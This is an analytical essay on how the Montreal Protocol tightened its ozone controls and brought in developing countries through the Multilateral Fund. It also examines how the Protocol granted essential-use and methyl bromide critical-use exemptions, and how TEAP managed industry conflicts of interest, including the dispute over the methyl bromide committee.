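The 1987 limits would not have saved the ozone layer, and some environmentalists criticised them for that. But DeSombre argues that governments could not have negotiated the later, stricter controls in 1985 or even 1987, and that each step made the next one easier.

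The first limit still had to be strict enough to worry companies. A 50% cut was a serious threat in countries such as the United States, where manufacturers had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans and had no other easy cuts left. Parson considers this threat crucial to the technology panel's success. Firms that had to replace CFCs anyway were willing to lend the panel their best engineers, who then found ways to cut further than the treaty required. This gave governments grounds to tighten the limits, and the tighter limits gave firms another reason to take part. Parson found that participation was less serious and the panel's reports were weaker where participants thought they could block further controls.

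Fixed review dates kept the tightening going. Article 6 already required regular reviews, so nobody had to persuade the others to reopen the limits. In London the Parties also wrote the next review into the CFC schedule itself, agreeing to meet in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". A company planning a new factory in 1990 could see that the limits would probably get stricter.

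The third element was the adjustment procedure, which let governments tighten limits without ratifying each change. A modest first limit would have been very risky without it. If every cut in CFCs had needed ratification, the London schedule would probably have taken effect in the second half of 1992, just as governments were preparing to replace it in Copenhagen.

### Money, delay and the consent of developing countries

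A procedure that binds countries against their will is of little use if those countries refuse to join the treaty. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's population, still had not joined when the London meeting opened. Both had growing industries that needed cheap refrigeration.

The original voting rule gave developing countries little reason to join. Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority, and the countries in that majority had to account for at least half of the Parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Canada, the United States, Europe and Japan accounted for about 80% of world consumption, so developed countries could block any change, while poorer countries' votes carried little weight. The London Amendment replaced this rule with the separate majorities for developing and developed countries.

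The Parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries runs it. Its decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the money alone, as the Stimson Center explains.

The bargaining over this was fairly open. Britain offered at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the treaty. India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and the new one met many of their concerns. India and China promised to recommend the amended treaty to their governments, and both were Parties by the Copenhagen meeting.

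The fund started quickly. By late 1992 it had approved 60 projects to eliminate more than 30,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, about a fifth of what the developing countries in the treaty consumed. But according to Down To Earth, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain had fallen behind on their contributions, and they and other Western countries wanted to move the fund into a facility run by the World Bank. Developing countries and the United States objected. The Parties eventually made the fund permanent and agreed to review it in 1995. By November 2023, contributions had reached $5 billion.

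Developing countries also kept their ten-year delay, though the Copenhagen meeting left some doubt about which schedule it should run from. Down To Earth reported that developing countries would have to stop using CFCs by the end of 2005, ten years after the new deadline for developed countries. Developing countries wanted to see how much money and technology they would receive before they accepted earlier deadlines. After the 1995 review, the Parties counted the ten years from the slower London schedule instead, which put the deadline at 2010.

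### The limits of the procedure

The Parties seem never to have decided an adjustment by the fallback vote. They adopted the London changes by consensus and have worked that way since. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that held out alone knew the others could outvote it. But consensus also gave reluctant governments a good deal of influence. In London a group of countries declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997 at the latest, three years before the date they had just agreed to. The European Commission said it had accepted the slower schedule reluctantly.

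Adjustments could also loosen a limit, since Article 2(9) does not restrict them to tightening. The Parties never used their separate power to cancel the 50% cut.

The parties did drop one early step, the 20% cut in CFCs due in July 1993. The London schedule let developed countries stay at their 1986 level until the end of 1994, in exchange for deeper cuts later. The Copenhagen meeting then brought in a 75% cut from January 1994, so the loosening lasted only six months. It probably had little effect, because many countries had already cut their use by more than the treaty required.

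## Who could keep using a banned chemical, and on whose advice?

The Copenhagen schedule cut developed countries' supply of new CFCs and halons to zero, with an exception for essential uses. The Parties decided, request by request and on TEAP's advice, which uses were essential and how much of the chemical each one needed. An exemption lets a country make or import more of a banned chemical. A country generally doesn't need one to use up its existing stocks, because the treaty limits new supply.

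### Two tests

For most chemicals the rules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, which the Parties adopted in Copenhagen in 1992. A use is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
- There is no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

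Even for an essential use, the Parties should allow new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and if existing stocks are too small or too poor in quality to meet the need.

Methyl bromide has a separate test. In 1997 the Parties agreed, by adjustment, that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005. They set out the grounds for exceptions in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*. A use is critical only if the government requesting the exemption determines that:

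- Without methyl bromide for that use, there would be a significant market disruption.
- No technically and economically feasible alternative is available to the user that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crops and circumstances in question.

The first condition replaces a social need with a commercial one. Society can function without winter tomatoes, but losing the crop might well disrupt a market. The second condition is also easier to meet, because an alternative counts only if it suits the particular user and crop. A fumigant that works on one farm may not qualify for another farm with different soil.

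The tests also differ in who applies them. Under Decision IX/6, TEAP reviews the alternatives, the stocks and the efforts to reduce use, but the requesting government judges for itself whether there would be a "significant" market disruption. The decision does not define "significant".

The critical-use test is stricter in one respect, because the applicant must show that it is making an appropriate effort to evaluate alternatives, bring them to market and get regulators to approve them. Developed countries must also show that they have research programmes.

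The U.S. government defended the separate test by pointing to significant differences between methyl bromide's uses and those of the other chemicals. Those differences are a fair reason to judge alternatives crop by crop, since a fumigant's performance depends on the soil, the climate and the pest, but a weaker reason to let governments certify for themselves that losing the chemical would disrupt their markets.

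### One request, from January to autumn

Farmers have to plan well ahead. The US EPA invited applications for 2005 in May 2002, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006). Teams of biologists and economists reviewed the applications, and the government sent its combined request to the Ozone Secretariat in February 2003.

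The international round now starts in January, when governments send in their requests, called nominations. In 2024 only Canada sent one, asking for 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide to treat the soil of a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in 2025. TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) evaluates that request.

TEAP's methyl bromide committee checks each request against Decision IX/6. It can recommend the full amount, recommend less because alternatives would meet part of the need, or recommend nothing. It can also declare itself "unable to assess" the request and ask for more information. The committee needs the Parties' approval to change its standard assumptions about matters such as dosage.

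The committee publishes its interim advice in May. For Canada, which had reported that it held no stocks, the committee recommended the full amount requested, 26% less than the Parties had approved for the previous year. In the summer, a working group open to all Parties discusses the interim advice, and a government that disagrees can supply more evidence. The committee then finishes its advice before the Parties' annual meeting in the autumn. The Parties approved 2.85 tonnes for Canada, minus any available stocks (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXXVI/8*).

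Essential-use requests follow much the same order. Governments submit them at least nine months before the meeting (six for halons), and TEAP reports at least three months before. TEAP must also say which existing exemptions no longer qualify.

### Emergencies and laboratories

A pest outbreak may need treatment before the next annual meeting. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* therefore lets a government use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency without prior approval, as long as it notifies the Secretariat. TEAP and the Secretariat then evaluate the use against the normal criteria and report to the Parties, who can give guidance for future emergencies. The 20-tonne limit, which the Parties can revise, is about seven times what Canada requested for the whole of 2025.

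Laboratories constantly need very small amounts of banned chemicals, for example to calibrate instruments. Reviewing every laboratory's request would have taken a lot of work for little benefit to the ozone layer, so in 1994 the Parties exempted laboratory and analytical uses as a group, subject to standard conditions. They later extended this exemption without an end date, and TEAP continues to review it. TEAP (2026) had nothing significant to add.

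### Halons and the stocks that replaced production

When developed countries stopped making halons in 1994, many buildings, ships and aircraft still depended on them. Some of these uses could easily have passed the first part of the essential-use test. But the Parties had decided in 1993 that none of them justified new production in 1994, because recycled halon could supply the uses that had no alternatives.

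The condition about stocks therefore mattered most. Because of it, the Parties did not have to argue about whether protecting a computer room was as important as protecting an aircraft. Users who still needed halon had to buy it from owners who no longer did, which gave those users a reason to look for alternatives.

This arrangement may not last, because TEAP now expects stocks of halon-1301, the gas used in aircraft cargo holds, to run out around 2035, give or take four years. Governments might then have to request new production for the first time in decades. Under the current procedure, each government would have to say how much it needs, but TEAP's fire suppression committee believes that no government will be able to work out its own civil aviation needs year by year. The committee has suggested that the Parties consider changing the process.

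Other regulators could make the shortage worse. The European Union is considering restrictions on PFAS, which include some halon substitutes. In March 2026 a committee of the EU's chemicals agency proposed a 12-year exemption for one of these substitutes in hand-held aircraft extinguishers. It proposed no exemption for a blend that contains the same chemical and might one day replace halon in cargo holds. If the EU bans the blend, airlines will have a stronger case for new halon.

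### Asthma inhalers

For years, most asthma inhalers used CFCs to push out the medicine. Patients clearly needed the inhalers, so the argument was about the alternatives to CFCs. Besides finding a new propellant, manufacturers had to reformulate each medicine and get regulators to approve it.

The Parties dealt with this by renewing the exemptions repeatedly. The Ozone Secretariat's list of decisions shows approvals of essential uses for 1999 and 2000, then for 2000 and 2001, then for 2001 and 2002. Because the periods overlapped, each meeting could reconsider the second year of the previous approval. This gave manufacturers some certainty and let governments take account of new inhalers as they reached the market.

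The Parties were still considering exemption requests in 2013, 17 years after the general ban on CFCs in developed countries. By then they stressed that CFC inhalers did not qualify where feasible and acceptable alternatives existed. The exemptions ended a few years later.

Inhaler makers are now moving away from HFCs, the propellants that replaced CFCs. At least ten companies appear to be developing products with gases that do less harm to the climate. TEAP reports that they face problems with regulatory approval, supplies of medical-grade propellant and acceptance by patients. Small manufacturers in poorer countries may struggle most, and some may have to merge or work with larger companies to stay in the market.

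Another long-lasting essential use was industrial rather than medical. Russia received an exemption to use CFC-113 in its aerospace industry in 2007, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Twenty-Fifth Meeting of the Parties* lists another decision on the same use in 2013.

### Methyl bromide and the 2004 meeting

Methyl bromide put much more strain on the system. For 2005, the first year of the ban, developed countries submitted more than 140 requests for a total of about 18,700 tonnes. The United States alone asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses.

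At their regular meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, the Parties could not agree on exemptions. They held an extraordinary meeting, the first in the treaty's history, in Montreal the following March. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) describes an argument mainly between the United States and the European Community. The Americans wanted exemptions lasting several years and said that farmers lacked affordable alternatives. The Europeans wanted yearly reviews, with the permitted amounts falling each time.

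Developing countries also complained that their farmers who had already given up methyl bromide might have to compete with American or European growers who sold some of the same crops and still used it. Colombia had used none since 1997. Brazil questioned whether exemptions requested on this scale were exceptional at all. A month later, a British minister told Parliament that methyl bromide should not be "phased back in by excessive critical uses" (Hansard 2004).

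The committee's advice did not settle the matter. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, explained that when members could not verify a claim from their own expertise, they gave the government the "benefit of the doubt". Many delegates disliked this, though a committee of volunteers probably had few alternatives with so many requests from farms it had never visited. The committee also asked the Parties to define economic feasibility, which suggests it had been applying a central part of the test without an agreed definition.

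The Parties' compromise set two limits for each country, one on total critical use and one on new production and imports. A country had to make up any difference from its stocks. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*, the United States could use 8,942 tonnes, with up to 7,659 from new supply and the other 1,283 from stocks. The negotiators set the limit on new supply at 30% of a country's 1991 level.

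American growers received about two-thirds of the 13,436 tonnes in the annex. Tomatoes accounted for 2,865 tonnes of the US total and strawberry fruit for 1,834. Other entries were tiny, such as Britain's 1.64 tonnes for traditional cheese stores and 50 kilograms for tobacco.

The Parties mostly followed the committee's recommendations but added an amount for Spanish strawberries that the committee had not finished assessing. They approved exemptions for one year only and put off the American proposal for longer ones. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/3* described exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations". In it, the Parties also took into account TEAP's advice that growers should not get an exemption if similar businesses nearby were already using a registered alternative.

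A second decision, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.I/4*, obliged governments that wanted further exemptions to submit a national plan for ending them. But it required TEAP to use the requesting government's chosen method when judging whether alternatives were affordable. The meeting also ordered a review of the committee's working procedures, including its rules on conflicts of interest.

Further approvals in November 2004 brought the total for 2005 to about 16,000 tonnes. It fell quickly after that, as TEAP's figures show.

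| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 18,700 | about 16,000 |
| 2007 | about 10,700 | about 9,200 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 741 | 611 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2017 | 341 | 290 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The increase in 2015 came when the ban began to apply to developing countries, which could then request exemptions too. By that year the American exemption had shrunk to about 377 tonnes, nearly all of it for strawberries and the rest for cured pork. Governments last submitted a critical-use request in 2025 and submitted none in 2026.

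### Could a court enforce the conditions?

The Parties attached conditions to their exemptions, but they had no inspectors to check that governments followed them. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), tried to get a US court to enforce the conditions.

In December 2004 the EPA had issued a rule that allowed American users the full 8,942 tonnes, including all 7,659 tonnes of new supply. NRDC argued that this broke the Parties' decisions in several ways. The EPA had not subtracted the country's full stocks from the new supply and would not disclose their size, though the evidence suggested they were at least as large as the entire 2005 exemption. The EPA also let people with no critical use buy from the stocks, and it had not rechecked whether 8,942 tonnes was the smallest feasible amount.

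The D.C. Circuit first had to decide whether NRDC could sue. The group's expert expected the new supply to cause more than ten deaths and 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. The court originally dismissed the case because the yearly risk to any one member was trivial. On rehearing, it looked at lifetime risk instead, which the EPA put at about one in 129,000 for non-fatal skin cancer. The court let the case go ahead because two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer as a result of the rule.

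NRDC then lost on the main question. The US Clean Air Act allows the EPA to grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and NRDC argued that the Protocol included the Parties' later decisions. The court ruled in August 2006 that those decisions were not "law" under the Act and that federal courts could not enforce them.

The court's reasoning was partly constitutional. If the Parties' decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international meeting or let that meeting amend a treaty without the Senate. The judges chose a reading of the Act that avoided this problem. Under the treaty, the Parties will agree on critical uses, but the text gives no details. The court called this an "agreement to agree". In its view, the later decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than clarifying an unclear term. The other Parties had also met again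 after the EPA issued its rule and had not started the treaty's non-compliance procedure against the United States.

The ruling had limits. Congress had expressly included adjustments in its definition of the Protocol, and both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. Judge Harry Edwards wrote separately to stress that the court had not decided whether rulings by international tribunals could bind the United States. The EPA had stayed within the limits the Parties approved, so the case did not test what would happen if it exceeded them. In January 2008 the same court rejected a challenge to the 2007 exemption, as ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008) reports.

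The court said other countries could enforce the decisions through negotiation. This was realistic for methyl bromide because the United States had to request a new exemption every year.

### Why most exemptions shrank and some lasted

Yearly renewal probably mattered most, because a new alternative could reduce the next exemption, whereas a three-year approval would have locked in the old amount. Even one-year approvals could be out of date by the time they took effect. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* allowed its member states only 2,777 tonnes for 2005, although the March 2004 meeting alone had approved about 4,010. The Commission found that alternatives had spread since governments drew up their requests. The EPA, by contrast, had allowed the full American amount.

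The limits on new supply helped too, because they forced countries to use some of their stocks. But countries could also use stocks to hide continuing demand. TEAP warns that a smaller exemption does not prove farmers have switched, since some may have been using methyl bromide they already had. Only governments requesting exemptions have to report their stocks. TEAP thinks developing countries may still hold about 1,000 tonnes from before their ban.

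Governments had to look for alternatives, which kept some pressure on them. The Parties asked Australia, for example, to submit results from its research on strawberry plants. In 2018 the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/9* repeated that developed countries making future requests had to show that research programmes were in place. But local rules sometimes restricted the alternatives themselves, and in 2013 the Parties told TEAP to take this into account.

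Canada's strawberry nursery shows that yearly renewal can achieve little when the amount is small and nobody objects. Canada requested 5.261 tonnes of methyl bromide every year from 2014 to 2021, and the figure began to fall only after that. In June 2025 Canada's pesticide regulator cancelled the chemical's use on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). The cancellation may have done more than the treaty to end the last exemption.

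The biggest remaining use of methyl bromide never went through this process. The treaty exempts quarantine treatment, which keeps pests from spreading between countries, and the treatment of goods shortly before export. Governments do not have to justify these uses to TEAP each year, and no cap applies. These uses consumed about 8,000 tonnes in 2024, half of what the Parties had approved for critical uses in 2005. The concentration of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling.

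The lack of yearly review is probably only one of the reasons. TEAP expects many countries to need methyl bromide against certain quarantine pests for a long time. But for treatment before export, it lists several safer alternatives that work at least as well, including heat, cold and other fumigants. It has suggested that the Parties consider limiting that part of the exemption.

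## How was industry influence managed, and did it work?

Many requests to keep using methyl bromide rested on claims that the committee's volunteers could not check themselves, and the people best able to check those claims often worked for companies that made or used the chemical. TEAP had the same problem in every field it covered. An engineer who has spent years designing refrigerators knows better than most officials whether a new refrigerant will work, but the engineer's employer may gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer.

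Companies also had reasons not to take part. Parson points out that a first-rate expert's time is among a firm's most valuable assets, and that no industry benefits from helping regulators restrict it. When companies do join this kind of assessment, he writes, they usually either defend what they already do or give advice too vague to use.

Relying on such experts risks industry capture, in which a body meant to serve the public comes to serve the companies it advises on or regulates. TEAP's reports would probably have been too pessimistic about substitutes if makers of the old chemicals had captured it, and would probably have favoured particular products if makers of the substitutes had.

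### Who sat on the panels?

The first technology panel came together in some haste in late 1988. Its organisers decided that most of the knowledge they needed was in private companies, so they recruited mainly from firms that used ozone-depleting chemicals. They added people from industry associations, governments, universities and environmental groups. At first they kept out employees of CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted those companies after years of obstruction. The exclusion was contentious and ended in 1990, after the first assessment.

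The panel that reached the optimistic 1989 finding on CFCs therefore included many CFC users but no CFC makers. The users needed something that would cool a refrigerator or clean a circuit board, and they had less reason than the makers to care whether it was a CFC.

The methyl bromide committee included producers from the beginning. In 1994 it had 65 members, about three times as many as a typical committee today.

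The UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes members' affiliations but does not appear to publish totals by sector. A partial count is possible for the task force estimating how much money developing countries will need from the treaty's fund. Of 16 experts in the Secretariat's *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members*, ten were independent experts or ran their own consulting firms, three worked at universities or research institutes, one at a government agency and one at a non-profit institute. Only one listed a manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, and he has retired.

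These labels understate the links to industry. One of the academics also consults for manufacturers. A co-chair of the foams committee, whom the Ozone Secretariat lists as an independent expert, develops formulations for the polyurethane industry. A task force on funding also needs fewer product engineers than a committee on refrigerants, so its membership is a poor guide to TEAP as a whole.

### The 2012 rules

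The Parties began updating TEAP's nomination and working procedures in 2011 with *Decision XXIII/10* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), which also asked TEAP to revise its draft recusal guidelines. They adopted the current rules a year later in *Decision XXIV/8* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat).

Governments nominate TEAP's members, including the committee co-chairs, and the Parties appoint them for up to four years at a time. The co-chairs choose the other committee members in consultation with TEAP and each candidate's government. People who currently represent a government under the treaty cannot serve. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the code of conduct forbids them to represent an outside interest before the panel.

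The committees should have a balance of expertise, including in the different alternatives. Each year, TEAP publishes a list of the skills it has and those it lacks, so that governments know whom to nominate.

Every year, members must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including patents, shares, jobs, consultancies, research grants and advice to governments on major treaty issues. They must also disclose the business interests of a partner or dependant, and who pays for their participation. They have 30 days to report any important change.

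An interest counts as a conflict if a reasonable person would think it significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, even if it does neither.

A member may withhold information on certain grounds, such as national security or commercial confidentiality, but must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This prevents a company from keeping its interests secret while its employee takes part. It also means a committee may lose the person who knows most about a new product.

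If someone questions a member's interests, the member and the co-chairs first try to resolve the matter themselves. They can seek advice from a small body of the officials who chair the Parties' meetings, and TEAP can request an outside mediator. If these steps fail, TEAP can recuse one of its own members from a defined area of work by a three-quarters majority, not counting the member concerned. For ordinary committee members, the committee's co-chairs decide, and the member can appeal to TEAP, where a decision again needs a three-quarters majority.

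On a panel of 20, recusal would take 15 of the other 19 votes, so five members could prevent it. Yet TEAP can dismiss a member altogether with fewer votes, a two-thirds majority, which would be 14 of 20. This is odd, though the Parties may have wanted to stop rivals from voting each other out of awkward discussions.

Recusal can also be partial. A member may be allowed to discuss a topic but not help decide it, and even a fully recused member may answer the group's questions. This keeps some of their expertise available.

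Meetings are closed, and only members and people they designate can see drafts. This probably makes it easier for an engineer to contradict their employer's public position, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a member with a conflict of interest stayed out of the discussion.

Several of these safeguards were already in the previous rules, which the Parties adopted in 1996 and later amended. The version in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* required service in a personal capacity, closed meetings and annual disclosure of business interests and company funding. But it did not define a conflict of interest or provide for recusal. TEAP interpreted the code, and members applied it to themselves. TEAP could also propose its own members after consulting their governments, while today only governments can nominate them. The main achievement of the 2012 reform was giving TEAP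 a procedure for handling conflicts that members disclosed.

### What a disclosure looks like

In January 2025 Helen Walter-Terrinoni, then a co-chair of the foams committee, signed a declaration published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. She was director of global climate policy at Trane Technologies, which makes air-conditioning equipment and paid for her work on TEAP. She had no patents or similar interests in the technologies under review, but she declared a financial interest because she might hold relevant shares through a mutual fund. She also gave policymakers technical information about changes in technology and sat on the board of a non-profit that supports such changes. She said she had not withheld anything as confidential.

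Trane has an obvious interest in rules on refrigerants, though probably less in rules on foams. But committee co-chairs also sit on TEAP, which reviews every committee's reports, including the refrigeration committee's. The declaration is quite informative, but it does not show whether she ever stepped aside from a topic.

### What the rules leave out

Members are volunteers, although the Secretariat pays the travel costs of many experts from developing countries and some others. Someone still has to pay for members' time, and a large company can spare an engineer for several weeks more easily than a small firm or an environmental group can. The rules require members to disclose their employer's support but do not forbid it. In 2025 and 2026, for example, a co-chair of the refrigeration committee reported that two industry associations paid for his travel.

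A ban on industry funding for experts might do more harm than good, because the Parties would have to pay for the experts or do without many of them. Disclosure at least lets governments take the funding into account when they read a report, but it doesn't bring in the experts who never join because nobody will pay for their time.

Strong opinions do not count as conflicts of interest. The Parties expected members to disagree, and excluding everyone with a firm view would have left the committees with few knowledgeable people. But opinions can be hard to separate from financial interests. Someone who has sold fumigants for 20 years may sincerely believe that farmers cannot manage without them. The rules rely on members who hold other views to balance such beliefs.

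Interests that have ended are also exempt if they can no longer reasonably affect a member's judgement. The same refrigeration co-chair listed Chemours, a chemical company spun off from DuPont, among his consulting clients in 2025 but not in 2026. Nothing in the declarations suggests that he did anything wrong, but a reader who saw only the 2026 declaration would not know about his work for Chemours.

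Conflicts over future jobs are even harder to manage. A pending job application counts as a current interest but the possibility of applying does not, so a member who hopes to join a chemical company next year has nothing to disclose until they apply. The code forbids former members to take improper advantage of their time on the panel, but it sets no waiting period before they can work for a company whose products they assessed. A waiting period would have drawbacks too, since many experts in a specialised field have only a few possible employers.

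### Competing firms as a check

Parson attributes TEAP's credibility mainly to how it put its working groups together. He thinks written rules and professional norms helped, but the panel also needed members with conflicting interests. Makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition so they could sell more, while firms that used CFCs would bear the cost if it went too fast. Each maker also preferred its own technology.

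Suppose a company claims that its new solvent can clean every kind of circuit board. A rival that sells a water-based cleaner has a reason to look for the solvent's weaknesses and the expertise to find them. An electronics manufacturer will want to see test results, because it must replace any boards that fail. If all three agree that the solvent works on certain boards, governments can have some confidence in the finding, even though none of the three is neutral.

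This works only if the experts know the same technology well enough to challenge each other and have a reason to be frank. According to Parson, the treaty's limits gave firms that reason, because a working group could solve problems that even a large company could not solve alone. Participants also learned which markets were about to change. The groups had protection from antitrust law, which might otherwise have discouraged competitors from working together.

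Canan and Reichman put more weight on the friendships and professional ties that formed in these groups. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because rivalry gave people a reason to test a claim and trust made it easier for them to accept the result.

Some good evidence supports this favourable view. A panel controlled by CFC producers would hardly have published forecasts so much more ambitious than the industry's earlier estimates. Parson also notes that critics accused TEAP of being too timid about as often as too bold. That is weaker evidence, since a panel criticised from both sides can still be wrong.

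Rivalry cannot correct a bias that everyone on a panel shares. Firms that disagree about which chemical should replace CFCs may still agree that it should be something they can sell. Parson adds that the method fails when a finding could make or ruin a particular company, because its rivals then stop sharing information.

### The dispute over the methyl bromide committee

The methyl bromide committee looked much like the others on paper, but as its co-chair Jonathan Banks pointed out in 1998, its producers had no plans to sell alternatives. A CFC maker could hope to sell its customers a new refrigerant, whereas a methyl bromide maker that admitted farmers had other options would lose business. Many users on the committee did not want to change either.

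The committee was divided from early on. While it was writing its 1994 report, manufacturers and many users fought to have it conclude that no alternatives existed. Members accused each other of bad faith, and some of the companies attacked the report when it came out. According to Parson's history of the treaty, TEAP's leaders said they had expected CFC producers to be obstructive in this way, but the producers never were after they joined.

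Even so, the companies did not get the conclusion they wanted. The 1994 report was rather vague, but it found that uses without a viable alternative made up less than 10% of 1991 methyl bromide consumption. In 1995 most members thought a 50% cut was feasible by 2001. Of the minority who disagreed, some thought users could give up methyl bromide completely by then, and others thought a cut of only a few per cent was possible.

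TEAP responded by recommending a smaller committee, and said the choice of experts should consider whether their companies sold alternatives. By 1997 the committee believed a 75% cut was possible. Industry said this estimate reflected political pressure from the United States, which then wanted an early international ban. The committee replied in open session that industry was protecting the status quo when it should have been developing alternatives. In 1998 the committee reported that alternatives existed for 95% of uses.

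Brian Gareau, a sociologist who attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2006, is the best-known critic of what happened next. He argues that the United States used technical and economic language to protect its strawberry and tomato growers from foreign competition. *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?* (Gareau, 2017) quotes his notes from Nairobi in November 2003, where an American delegate warned that refusing the exemptions "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that made international progress possible. Gareau reads this as a threat to leave the treaty, though the delegate's words are less definite.

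At the same meeting, David Doniger of NRDC said the committee had found inadequate support for two-thirds of the American request. He added that the United States had already cut its methyl bromide use by 70% and now wanted to increase it again. Four months later, in Montreal, the committee supported an American suggestion and recommended that the Parties grant the exemptions. A European delegate complained that the co-chair was making recommendations as if in "some kind of auction system".

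Gareau also criticises the evidence behind the American request. The growers' case drew on research by economists and scientists at the University of California, Davis, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, which represents the growers. Their studies suggested some growers would lose income and market share without methyl bromide. Other economists estimated that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs in the government's request. The commission's funding is a good reason to check the Davis studies carefully, but it does not show they were wrong. The Davis researchers and the other economists also made different assumptions about prices, yields and how much consumers would buy.

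Gareau's evidence shows convincingly that growers influenced the outcome, but less convincingly that they captured the committee. From 1994 to 1998 the committee repeatedly found that most users had alternatives, despite strong opposition from some of its own members, whereas a captured committee would probably have found the opposite.

The growers had more success with their government. Under the critical-use test, the government judged market disruption itself. A general finding that alternatives existed for 95% of uses could not show whether they would work on a given farm in California. The committee still had some influence over the result, and its habit of giving governments the benefit of the doubt probably helped the growers. But much of the problem came from the question the Parties had told the committee to answer.

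NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* reports that growers in Europe, Australia and many other places quickly cut their use of methyl bromide, and that most of these places stopped using it entirely. The United States was the one big exception, although it had led the push for the 1997 agreement. All these countries dealt with the same committee, so its membership alone cannot explain why the American phase-out took so much longer. Differences in soil, pests and local rules may explain part of the delay, but American politics probably explains a good deal of it.

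The two camps partly agree. Parson's theory predicts poor results where companies think they can block controls, and Gareau has described methyl bromide as the only abuse of its kind in the treaty's history. Gareau also co-wrote the 2015 introduction with Canan, Reichman and Andersen. The camps disagree more about why the CFC phase-out went so well. Gareau thinks it succeeded largely because it suited the biggest producers.

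### DuPont and the market for substitutes

DuPont was for years a leading opponent of regulation. In 1981 it and ICI, the main British producer, stopped their research on alternatives. The alternatives looked expensive, and some new studies had predicted less ozone loss than earlier ones. DuPont changed its policy later in the decade, when it came to expect regulation.

A ban offered some advantages to a company like DuPont. The substitutes were harder to make than CFCs and could be patented, so smaller companies would struggle to compete. By 1988 DuPont had patented a process for making two HCFCs to replace CFC-11. The three smallest American CFC producers had all been sold by 1989, and by 1990 the largest companies were closing CFC plants.

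DuPont could profit from a ban, but these facts don't show that profit was its main reason for accepting one. No substitute was ready to replace CFCs across the market in 1987, and the new business was risky. One of the HCFCs that DuPont had patented turned out to destroy more ozone than expected. Parson therefore doubts that the company accepted the treaty simply for profit. DuPont's own scientists had also come to accept the evidence on ozone loss, and their influence is hard to separate from the commercial motives.

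The panel's advice did not always suit the producers. The panel expected changes to products and processes to replace most CFCs, and many of these changes would earn a company like DuPont nothing. A panel that wanted to protect chemical sales would have had little reason to promote water-based cleaning or "no-clean" electronics.

The advice on HCFCs was closer to what the producers wanted. In 1991, after producers had joined, the panel argued for giving companies time to recover the cost of HCFC plants. A neutral panel might have argued the same, but the argument suited some members' employers, and governments later shortened the HCFC schedule. Of all the panel's advice on CFCs, this is where it seems most reasonable to suspect industry influence.

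### Which explanation fits best?

Industry experts helped the treaty more than they hindered it. Conflict-of-interest rules, rivalry between firms, profits from substitutes and the near-certainty of a ban could each explain why. The table roughly compares these explanations across the three main groups of chemicals. Its third row is a judgement based on how governments behaved.

| | CFCs | Halons | Methyl bromide |
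|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal procedure when the Parties set the final date | No | No | No |
| Producers had substitutes to sell | Yes | Few | No |
| Users had a good chance of delaying the ban | No | No | Yes, in the United States |
| Result in developed countries | New supply ended in 1996, with a few exemptions | New supply ended in 1994 | Exemptions for about 20 years after 2005 |

Conflict-of-interest rules cannot explain the panels' early success. The Parties set the final phase-out dates for CFCs and halons in 1992 but did not adopt the recusal procedure until 2012. Most of the fall in methyl bromide exemptions also came before 2012. The rules may have made the panels more trustworthy since then, but they have not been tested in a dispute as hard as the early ones over methyl bromide.

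**Rivalry between firms** is a better explanation. It was strong in refrigeration and electronics, where many companies offered competing solutions, and weak among methyl bromide producers, who all wanted to keep selling the same product. But rivalry alone doesn't explain why the companies took part, since refrigerator makers had competed for decades before 1987 without helping governments restrict CFCs.

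**Profits from substitutes** helped with CFCs, but they were not essential. Developed countries stopped making halons before new substitute chemicals were widely on sale, mostly by using less and recycling existing supplies, which offered halon producers little new business.

**The near-certainty of a ban** is the explanation that fits all three cases best. After 1987, and even more after 1990, a company that used CFCs had little hope of keeping them for long. Its best option was to find a substitute quickly, and TEAP could help. Methyl bromide users also had a legal deadline, but American growers had good reason to expect it to be delayed. US law originally required a phase-out by 2001, but the government later delayed this to 2005 to match the treaty, then asked for large exemptions. For these growers, lobbying for more time could be more profitable than testing a new fumigant.

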